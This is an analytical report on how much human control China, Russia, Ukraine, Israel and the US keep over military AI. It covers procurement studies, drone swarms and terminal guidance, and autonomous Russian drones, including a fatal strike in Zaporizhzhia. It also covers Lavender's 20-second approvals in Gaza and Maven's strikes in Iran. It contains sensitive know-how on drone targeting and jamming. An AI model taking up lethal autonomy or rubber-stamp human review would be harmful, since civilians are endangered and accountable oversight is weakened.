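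Lim replies that the idea of substituting AI for commanders gets almost no support in *PLA Daily*. Its articles limit AI to processing information, generating options and assisting. Those that defend human command mostly do so in professional terms, and articles that refer to the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber those that refer to party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into that ratio, because an officer who defends commanders in professional language may also be protecting his profession from political interference.

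The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the newspaper's articles are about authority and the CSET researchers are worried about judgment. An inexperienced commander who always picks the plan that software ranks first still makes every final decision, as *PLA Daily* requires. But the newspaper's position is evidence against a stronger version of the thesis, in which the leadership openly transfers decisions from officers to machines.

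There is little evidence about motives. A procurement request shows what the PLA wants, but usually not why. Bresnick and colleagues themselves find that many Chinese projects resemble American ones, and few people would infer from the Pentagon's purchase of Maven that it distrusts its officers' judgment. Lim goes further and describes replacing commanders' judgment with AI as something that would be imposed on the PLA against its stated position. But Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so if he has decided to replace commanders' judgment, he is letting the newspaper publish arguments against his decision.

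### The purges

The debate has become more pressing because Xi has removed so many experienced officers. He purged several senior commanders in his first term and began a much larger purge around 2023. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, a CSIS study by Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who had gone missing from important meetings or showed other signs of trouble. In February 2026 only 11 of 52 key posts had a permanent holder, and acting officers filled 23 more. On January 24 the defense ministry had announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience.

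The PLA still functions, and Chinese military activity in the region increased in 2025, but Lin and colleagues see signs that large exercises suffered. In 2024 the PLA launched two major exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that had angered Beijing. In 2025 the delays were 19 and 12 days. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. These numbers are small, and exercises vary from year to year.

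Lim argued in August 2026 that the party's Central Committee could refill the commission in a single meeting, so Xi must find the vacancies acceptable. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin, the commission's one remaining general, to the Politburo, but left him and Xi as the commission's only members, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). That fits Lim's reading, but Xi may also just be waiting for the next commission. The current one's term ends in the autumn of 2027, when observers expect a new one, according to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). Xi has been filling lower posts. By November, The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) had identified new theater commanders from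 the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing.

Lim thinks the purges and the investment in AI may both be part of one bet by Xi, that technology can offset the damage he has done to his army. The dates only partly fit this view. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, about six years before the current purge began, so the AI program can't have started as a remedy for it. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow finds that officers' biographies mostly support a simpler explanation, that Xi wants to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA and get it ready for combat by 2027. Combat readiness could also be why he is investing in AI. Still, the loss of so many commanders may make AI more attractive to him now than it was in 2017.

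### False reports as data

Lim's more original objection to the substitution strategy is that the purges spoil the data it would need. FPRI had already argued that subordinates in China filter intelligence to suit their leaders, and Nye (2026) made the related point in *The Mountaintop Mirage* that officers no longer give honest assessments. Lim adds that these false reports would also get into the software.

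In an invented example, a brigade has 100 armored vehicles, of which 70 run. Its commander has seen two predecessors disappear, so he reports 95. Headquarters uses planning software to assess an attack that needs 85 vehicles, and the software rates it feasible. An experienced staff officer who knew the brigade might have doubted the figure of 95, but software trained on years of similar reports has no basis for flagging it, and its answer looks like a calculation. If the brigade also invents its exercise results, software trained on those results may rate tactics as effective when they don't work.

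The problem is worst for systems that depend on what people report, such as readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records. Software that identifies ships in satellite images or tracks submarines is much less affected, because its data doesn't come from frightened officers. If Lim is right, the purges do the least damage to AI that finds targets and the most to AI meant to make up for poor commanders.

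*PLA Daily* often discusses bad data. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to subjects such as training data and data quality, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But no article connected officers' fear of the purges with the quality of the data that military AI would use. The newspaper has warned about AI that flatters generals, but hasn't discussed the possibility that they might give it false information. Lim suggests that the writers either don't see the connection or can't print it, and accepts that open sources can't settle which is true. The commission knows about false reporting, because it warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025.

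This is an inference about how fear affects reporting. Lim gives no example of a false report that misled a Chinese AI system, and strict punishment for fabrication might make some officers more honest. The PLA also had poor data before the current purge. Authors in the CSET sample, writing between 2020 and 2022, complained that exercises were less intense than real combat and that some military records existed only on paper.

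Software might even catch some of the lies. If the brigade claims 95 working vehicles but burns fuel for 70 and keeps ordering engines, a program that compares the records could flag the difference. Wang and colleagues report that units in the PLA's army, navy and air force already use AI to manage warehouses, so some of these records may exist. An officer could falsify the fuel and spare-parts records too, but he would need help from more people, any of whom might report him.

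## What the Chinese military is buying and testing

The PLA publishes notices for some of the AI it wants to buy, and researchers have reviewed thousands of them. The PLA clearly wants software that finds targets and software that lets one person direct dozens of drones. But the published research on these notices doesn't settle whether a person would have to approve an attack, and neither do China's patents, parades and televised tests.

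### More than 9,000 requests

A request for proposal is a public notice in which a military describes something it wants to buy and invites bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studies more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched a larger collection of notices by keyword and had an OpenAI language model judge which ones concerned AI. The model also translated them into English. The researchers then read a large number themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text. Their *Foreign Affairs* article about China's weak officer corps draws on the same CSET research.

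The "AI-related" requests include virtual-reality equipment, factory robots and data collection, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of weapons. In one request about security systems, the PLA wanted more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests for each task because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also left out references to individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their reading.

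Some of the command software the PLA wanted would help headquarters follow world events. It would collect news, social media posts and business data and use them to predict unrest or political tension. Such software could do serious harm even though it controls no weapons. For example, if an American aircraft carrier turned north to avoid a typhoon during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese software might rate the turn as preparation for an attack. A person would still decide how to respond, but would be acting on a false alarm. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the United States may need new ways of signaling its intentions if Chinese leaders come to rely on such programs.

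Other requests were closer to combat. One was for software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such systems can coordinate surveillance or missile attacks, but the study doesn't specify which use the PLA had in mind or whether the aircraft would be armed.

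Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the early steps of the kill chain, in which a force finds a target, fixes its position and tracks it. For example, the PLA wanted AI to identify submarines from sonar data and to spot camouflaged soldiers. A few requests concerned damage assessment. These uses are mostly decision support, and someone still has to choose whether to attack.

But some of the AI the PLA wanted would work after launch, when nobody is approving anything. It would improve how torpedoes home in on their targets and help missiles tell a target from background clutter. Fire-and-forget missiles also operate without approval after launch, and the Congressional Research Service still classes them as human in the loop.

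In the requests about space, the Chinese word translated as "target" may simply mean an object that a sensor has detected, so "target detection" could refer to tracking satellites.

### Human approval in the requests

Probasco and colleagues report no request that requires a person to approve an attack, supervise a system while it acts, or be able to stop it. They also report no request for a weapon that attacks without approval. In the requests they describe, people are mainly users of the systems. For instance, the PLA wanted displays of network traffic to help operators notice anomalies. The clearest case of a machine acting by itself is in cyber defense, where the PLA wanted tools that respond automatically to newly discovered vulnerabilities. Commercial security software can already do some of this.

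The missing requirement is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't care about human approval. The researchers mostly summarize what the PLA wanted to buy, and they may have left out routine clauses about operators. Many of the products also don't need such a clause, since a company that builds software for classifying sonar signals doesn't need to know who may fire a torpedo. The PLA may also have internal rules on human approval that apply even if a solicitation doesn't mention them, as Directive 3000.09 does for American weapons.

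For the system that controls 80 aircraft, the study gives only that number and the distance, 200 miles. The full specifications would be much more informative, because they would show what the operator sees, which commands need confirmation, and what an aircraft does if it loses contact.

The sample also leaves out the most relevant purchases. It contains no classified notices, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers. A PLA order for a drone that finds and attacks tanks without supervision would probably not appear in this study.

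The projects that do appear look experimental. Most had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may have low expectations for each one, and they can't tell which produced anything that works.

### Who wins the contracts

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That might pay for a prototype or some servers, but not for a fleet of combat drones.

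The US Army alone requested $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?* That figure isn't directly comparable to the Chinese total, which excludes secret contracts. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so most of what it buys isn't included in that total.

The number of award notices for May to December rose by about 20% (the study gives 16%), from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their total value rose by 12.5%.

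The three biggest state-owned contract winners were the electronics company CETC, the space company CASC and the arms maker Norinco. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state firms or research institutions. McFaul and colleagues caution that many of them probably have informal or hidden ties to the state.

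This mix of suppliers matters a little for human control. An established missile maker has worked with the PLA's rules for decades, but a young company that adapts a commercial program for a drone may know nothing about them. The PLA would then have to check for itself that an operator can stop the drone.

### Drones that track targets

In October 2025, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that use AI to recognize and track targets and to fly in formation "with little human intervention". This phrase is probably the closest the public documents come to the claim that China plans to do without human control. But recognizing targets, tracking them and keeping formation all happen before an attack, and a drone that does all three on its own may still need a human's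 permission to fire.

One of the patents is from Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research. Its researchers used a DeepSeek model to improve a drone swarm's decision-making against "low, slow, small" threats, meaning other drones and light aircraft. The task is defensive and the targets are equipment, as with the battery facing thirty drones.

Reuters also found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied them. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometers per hour. "Combat support" can mean carrying ammunition, so this too is little evidence of whether the vehicle can fire by itself.

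Some of the claims in these documents are hard to believe as stated. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, and no staff plans a battle that way. The system may well be fast, but the comparison reads like advertising, and Reuters could not verify it.

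### DeepSeek in the PLA

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, searched the PLA's procurement website for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of notices over six months that called for tools based on the company's models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the website, which carries about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts.

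PLA researchers like DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power and can run on Chinese chips. They hope to run it on drones and uncrewed boats, which could then keep working when jamming cuts their connection to a distant computer. This matters for human control because the people who program a drone decide whether it may also keep attacking after it loses that connection.

The PLA's experts also have doubts. According to Cheung and Lau, some found that one DeepSeek model produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". Evaluators complained about small test samples and results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress. Others warned that opaque reasoning could weaken human oversight and make it unclear who is accountable for a killing. Even institutions that support using DeepSeek want oversight that preserves human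 authority.

Supporters of wide deployment proposed "federated verification", watermark tracing and multifactor authentication as remedies. These would mainly protect the model from tampering and leaks, and would not give an officer more time to examine a target or a better reason to reject one.

The PLA has also asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They argue for tighter limits on chip exports, so they have some reason to stress how useful these models are to the PLA. But they acknowledge that public documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

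### One soldier and 200 drones

China has also shown drone-control systems on television. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV aired details of a test by the National University of Defense Technology and reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). On March 25 China demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. One person reportedly directed more than 90 drones against a strike zone with three similar-looking targets (SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*).

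A high ratio of drones to people doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control of the shooting. If an operator needs 10 seconds to check a target, approving 200 separate attacks would take more than half an hour, which is too slow for most battles. But 90 drones attacking three targets require only three approvals, which take 30 seconds. The number of targets per operator therefore matters more than the number of drones, but the broadcasts give the least evidence about it. Checking three targets in a test area is also much easier than checking targets in a town full of vehicles.

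CETC makes the bolder claim that one person can control 96 drones and that they can operate with no signal and no human control, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The meaning of "operate" is vague, and a manufacturer has good reason to leave it that way because it sounds more impressive. If it means that the drones keep formation or fly home, many commercial drones do something similar. If it means that they continue attacking, nobody could suspend the attack, and the swarm would fail China's own test at the UN for an "acceptable" autonomous weapon.

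CETC is more careful in an article by its research institute, which warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (reported in the state-run *Global Times* by Liang, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026)). One analyst in Taiwan thinks China may nonetheless have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms, while remaining behind in military AI overall (Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

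These demonstrations fit Michael Horowitz's argument that autocrats want a few trusted people to control a large force, but other explanations fit equally well. Any army would like to need fewer operators, and the Pentagon is experimenting with swarms too.

The PLA also has to defend itself against swarms. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) describes footage from January 2026 in which a Chinese navy unit practiced using ship-based missiles and other interceptors against several waves of low-flying attack drones. A crew facing such an attack would have the same reason to turn on an automatic mode as the American crew in Robert Work's Aegis example.

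### The September 2025 parade

On September 3, 2025, China displayed three formations of uncrewed weapons at a military parade in Beijing marking 80 years since the end of the Second World War. The descriptions in the table come from *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025) by CGTN, the state broadcaster's English-language service.

| Formation | Equipment and tasks | Reported autonomy |
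|---|---|---|
| Land | Vehicles for reconnaissance, assault, mine clearing and squad support | Remote operation, with some ability to move independently and work in groups |
| Sea | Uncrewed submarines and systems that lay underwater mines | "Independent target identification" and group attacks |
| Air | Strike drones, "wingman" aircraft, uncrewed fighters and ship-based helicopters | Automatic coordination with one another |

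The sea formation is described as having the most autonomy, which makes technical sense because radio waves travel badly through seawater, so an uncrewed submarine often can't contact anyone without coming near the surface. A rule requiring human approval for every attack would therefore be hardest for a navy to follow underwater. But CGTN's phrase covers only identification and leaves open whether the submarine may then attack. One of the vehicles on display, the AJX-002, lays mines, according to Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout*. Mines can kill without human approval even if they don't use AI.

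Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025) described the land robots as "robotic wolves" that can hunt down enemy soldiers, whereas CGTN described land equipment that people can operate remotely. Both could be accurate, since a person can hunt soldiers with a remotely operated robot.

Another state media report, by Peng (2025), in *China's New Sword*, suggested a future in which soldiers might no longer be needed on the front lines. Soldiers away from the front can still control weapons. The pilot of an American Reaper drone, for example, may decide when to fire from Nevada, thousands of miles from the front.

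A parade is also uncertain evidence that a weapon works. The largest uncrewed aircraft looked like a stealth fighter about the size of China's J-10. The War Zone's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) says it might already be able to fly or might be a very realistic mock-up. Janes, a defense intelligence company, said the parade appeared to confirm that specialized air force and navy units had adopted several of the drones.

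Evidence of practical testing is better for drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. Chinese combat units began helping to test such methods as early as 2024, according to the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. One Chinese drone of this type, the FH-97A, would be controlled remotely by the crew of another aircraft, according to NIDS, a Japanese defense research institute. It could scout, act as a decoy, jam radars or carry small munitions. NIDS sees parallels with what American forces have pursued since about 2010, and the US Air Force is developing its own uncrewed wingmen. In both countries, the basic concept includes a pilot who directs the drones, but it doesn't specify how much the pilot has to approve while also trying to survive an air battle.

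### The AI commander in Shijiazhuang

The Chinese project that sounds most like a machine in overall command is simulation research. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that engineers had built an AI "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University in Shijiazhuang (Chen, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who asked whether general AI should have authority to fire, work at the same college.

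The virtual commander had supreme authority over simulated campaigns in large computer war games that involved every branch of the PLA. It worked only in the college's laboratory and had no authority over real forces. According to Chen, China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA.

An ordinary reason to build such a program is to test war plans faster. Suppose planners want to test an invasion plan under 500 combinations of weather, losses and enemy reactions. If a general needed a day to play through each one, the test would take well over a year. A program that imitates the general could finish much sooner. The team led by Jia Chenxing designed the virtual commander to copy human commanders' experience, ways of thinking and personality, including their flaws. Copying the flaws helps if the aim is to predict what a real commander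 would do, but it would make little sense in a program meant to replace him.

A later abstract from the same lead engineer supports this reading. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) describes an effort to make it easier to run simulations with a "man-not-in-loop" pattern, which here means that nobody has to sit at a computer and play the commander. Someone who found the phrase through a keyword search could easily mistake it for evidence that China wants to take people out of the loop in war.

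A program that has fought thousands of simulated campaigns might still one day advise a real headquarters, and staff who had watched it win might find its advice hard to reject. But other Chinese engineers doubted that machines were ready for decisions at this level. *Application Mode Research on Hybrid Intelligence Wargame* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says traditional war games are slow because they depend too much on people in the loop. Yet it finds that programs trained by trial and error could play an enemy force only in small tactical fights, because campaign decisions were too complex. It proposes combining such programs with human judgment. Defense One (2025) reports that War Skull, another Chinese war-gaming system, is also of unproven value in real combat.

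The US Army has run a comparable experiment. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the Army's Command and General Staff College used large language models to play a higher headquarters in a training exercise. That exercise does not show that the Army plans to put a chatbot in charge of a real corps. Likewise, the virtual commander in Shijiazhuang, though more ambitious, does not show that China plans to put an AI in command of real forces.

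A more important sentence in Chen's article describes real drones and robot dogs near the front as getting more freedom to move and fire, while people at headquarters keep command. Some Chinese military theorists recommend much the same division. The sentence describes a general trend and doesn't specify whether the drones need approval for each shot.

### From a patent to an attack

Suppose a Chinese university patents software that lets a drone lock on to a truck and follow it through smoke and trees. The PLA could use it in drones with different degrees of human control. One drone might draw a box around the truck on an operator's screen and wait for permission to fire, with the human in the loop. Another might fire after ten seconds unless the operator objects, with the human on the loop. A third might have no data link and attack whatever truck it finds, with the human out of the loop.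 The same patent would cover the tracking software in all three, and the difference between them could be a few lines of code or a setting that the crew can change.

Patents are weak evidence of what an army uses, because a patent office considers whether an invention is new, not whether an army has adopted it or under what orders. Researchers may also file patents to advance their careers or to keep competitors away. A tender is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that a military unit wanted a product and probably had money for it. But the tender may attract no bids, the prototype may fail, or the unit may abandon the product after trying it for a few months. If the product does enter service, commanders still have to decide when crews may use its automatic mode.

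The tenders and patents are evidence that the PLA may later be able to remove human control. A drone can't pick its own targets without software to recognize them, and China is working on such software in many places. The documents are much weaker evidence that the PLA will choose to remove human control. Instructions for what a drone does after losing contact would be far better evidence of that, as would training manuals that set out when an operator must intervene.

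A *Diplomat* article on Chinese research into lethal drone swarms for fighting in cities draws a stronger conclusion. According to the summary in CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, it argues that the PLA wants to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and strike with minimal human oversight. Research on lethal swarms is more relevant to the question of human control than a request for sonar software. If several institutes are designing swarms that would choose and attack people in a city without human approval, that is a serious concern, even if the PLA has not yet bought one.

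But the same method would make the United States look alarming too. The Pentagon wants AI agents that help with everything up to "kill chain execution", and it set out to buy thousands of autonomous drones under Replicator. Its elite units are experimenting with swarms, and its Maven system already proposes targets in war. Probasco and colleagues cite a US Navy solicitation for a "Virtual Agent for Data Fusion and Understanding" as a parallel to the PLA's ship-tracking software. A Chinese analyst who read only these program descriptions could conclude, on equally thin evidence, that the Americans had decided to do without human approval.

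## How much human control there has been in recent wars

In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, humans seem to have approved nearly all the attacks for which there is good evidence, but some people checked very little before approving them. Russia and Ukraine have both tried drones that pick their own targets.

The best evidence is wreckage and on-the-record admissions. Accounts from anonymous insiders come next, and are more convincing when several agree. Manufacturers' claims and articles that only repeat another outlet's reporting are weaker.

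### How a drone loses its pilot

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone and steers it by radio, so the attack depends on a working link. A jammer breaks the link by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area of 200 to 300 meters around a valuable target, and large ones with their own generators that cover much more ground. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones as well.

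Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometers per hour travels 33 to 50 meters. Pilots therefore often lose control just before impact. With terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call "last-mile" navigation, a computer on the drone steers it through this final stretch.

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target in the video.
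2. The pilot confirms a target and the software locks on to it, typically from about a kilometer away.
3. The onboard computer follows the target from one camera image to the next and steers toward it, correcting for wind and for the target's movement.
4. The drone strikes, even if jamming has cut the link by then.

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and a unit may need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews, not trials, and some interviewees sell the software, so the improvement may be smaller. But the technology has spread quickly, as one would expect if it works. In 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly 2 million drones a year, it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. The newsletter Trench Art dates the first large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025, and on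 longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

A person has chosen the target, so a human is in the loop in the same sense as with a fire-and-forget missile. But if the link is down, nobody can call off the attack while the drone covers the last kilometer, which takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometers per hour.

Ukraine is automating air defense even further. In June 2026 it announced that it had successfully tested an interceptor drone in combat against a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator selects the target with one click, and the interceptor flies to it and guides itself in. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports the defense minister's claim that this automated 95% of the engagement. The remaining 5% presumably includes the click, which matters most for human control. A quick approval is less worrying here than in an attack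 on people because a Shahed has no crew. The newest jet-powered versions also fly at 500 to 600 kilometers per hour, which leaves little time to decide.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a person or software steered a drone, even with video of the attack. The maker of Russia's Lancet attack drone has said it hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and the upgrades the company advertises imply that AI plays a decisive role in the final approach. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists who analyzed footage of one such strike thought a person had probably steered the drone all the way. But a Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over for the final approach. Both accounts could be true if operators use the feature only some of the time.

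### Drones that choose their own targets

In March 2025 CSIS concluded that weapons able to find, select and attack targets by themselves were not yet on the battlefield. That June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart on their own. A year later there was good evidence of Russian and Ukrainian drones designed to do this, though they were apparently still being tested.

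Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured Russian V2U drones found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to recognize objects. Ukrainian forces had also seen V2Us choose targets and fly in groups, apparently staying together by recognizing each other's markings. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. She is careful about Russian claims and rejects some of them. In the same study, she found no sign that a much-advertised swarm system from the company Kronshtadt had ever reached the battlefield.

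The best-documented attack took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A small Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and, once near it, to choose the exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

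The investigators had several reasons for thinking so. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data on these was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drones used for navigation and code that they said showed which objects the drones had learned to recognize.

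Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the original article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The public account of what the code does also comes only from the investigators, who work for a government at war with Russia. So there is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but somewhat weaker evidence that it was choosing a target.

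If the account is right, someone in the Russian military still made the most important decision, which was to attack a gas station in a city. The software only had to select which part of it to hit. An American lawyer might argue that the drone was semi-autonomous because an operator had selected the gas station. The three people may have died because of a navigation error, not because the software targeted them. None of this makes the attack more acceptable. A human in the loop who had approved attacking the gas station would presumably have approved hitting the propane tanks too.

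The number of such drones Russia uses is uncertain. Ukraine dates the tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. On July 3, three days before the deaths, DSnews (2026) reported a claim by a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" that Russian forces had begun using autonomous Molniya drones there on a mass scale. That may be true of that city, but Kramer describes the system as experimental.

Ukraine has reportedly tested similar weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses the older of two claims, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Ten drones are said to have cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in what the developers called "Terminator mode". The test may have happened, but the evidence is weak. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who benefits from the publicity.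 It surfaced only in June 2026, Kyiv has not confirmed it, and researchers who interviewed dozens of Ukrainian insiders for CSIS reported nothing like it.

The other claim is much better supported. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defense minister, said that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot. The drone was not in mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. Fedorov said he might work on AI weapons of this kind, among other technologies, if he moved to the private sector, so he too had some reason to praise them. But he had until recently run the ministry, he spoke on the record, and the admission was awkward for a government that reportedly requires a person to check each target. Meduza notes that no deaths were reported from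 these strikes.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's best-known military AI systems propose targets for people to approve, but do not fire weapons themselves. The controversy is about how carefully those people checked the targets.

Gospel mainly recommends buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a machine could now produce 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. The army has publicly described Gospel as a tool that recommends targets to an intelligence analyst.

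The Israeli army's Lavender system recommends people as targets. In *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described how the army had used the system. By their account, it drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people.

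The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let analysts rely on it for junior militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, and described himself as little more than "a stamp of approval". The officers also said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

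If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers said some of them were police or civil defense workers, or people who shared a name with a militant. The check they described would only have caught cases where the software had picked a woman, so it could not have caught most of these mistakes, including any man marked because he shared a militant's name.

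Approving 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours of work, which 26 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. At ten minutes per name, the same people would need about a month. That is a long time in a war, but the army could have assigned more people. If the officers' account is accurate, the lack of checking resulted largely from decisions about how many people to assign and how fast to bomb.

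The army denied much of this. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Later reporting cast doubt on the denial. Days afterward, the *Guardian* reported on a 2023 talk in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described how machine learning had helped find unknown members of militant groups. He also said that people make the final decision. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even on a low-ranking fighter. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but said it followed the law.

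The army's own people have confirmed that such software exists and that the limits on civilian deaths became looser. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% still come only from the officers in Abraham's investigation. Their accounts are fairly good evidence, because six people with direct experience said similar things, some of them against their own interest. But no outside inspector appears to have seen the records, and the officers may have worked in units where the checking was unusually poor. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

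Another officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that a system had listed high-school students as possible militants because their profiles contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. The spreadsheet was an exam list with at least 1,000 names. He noticed the mistake because he looked at the evidence behind the recommendation, which would be hard to do in 20 seconds.

### A thousand targets in a day

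The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, the American targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, from the little-known website Developments Today, gives a similar number and describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals to rank and recommend targets.

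The 1,000 targets American forces struck in a day work out at one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long an officer had to consider each target, because many people can review targets at the same time. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each could spend 72 minutes on a target and the force would still strike one every 86 seconds.

Much of the review would also have happened before the war. Armies keep lists of an enemy's bases, radars and headquarters, and update them in peacetime. An officer might have studied a radar site for two weeks in 2025 and needed only a minute on the day of the strike to confirm that it had not moved. One approval can also cover several targets, such as every hangar at an air base. But reviewers who reject some proposals have to examine more than 1,000 to approve 1,000. The time spent per target could have been hours or almost nothing. Working it out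 would require knowing how many people reviewed targets, when they did so and how many they rejected.

The 20-second figure from Gaza is different because an officer was describing how long he himself had spent on each target. Nobody has published an equivalent for Iran. The closest is a general remark, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that advanced AI tools can turn work that took hours or even days "into seconds". The remark could refer to collecting information, deciding what to attack, or both.

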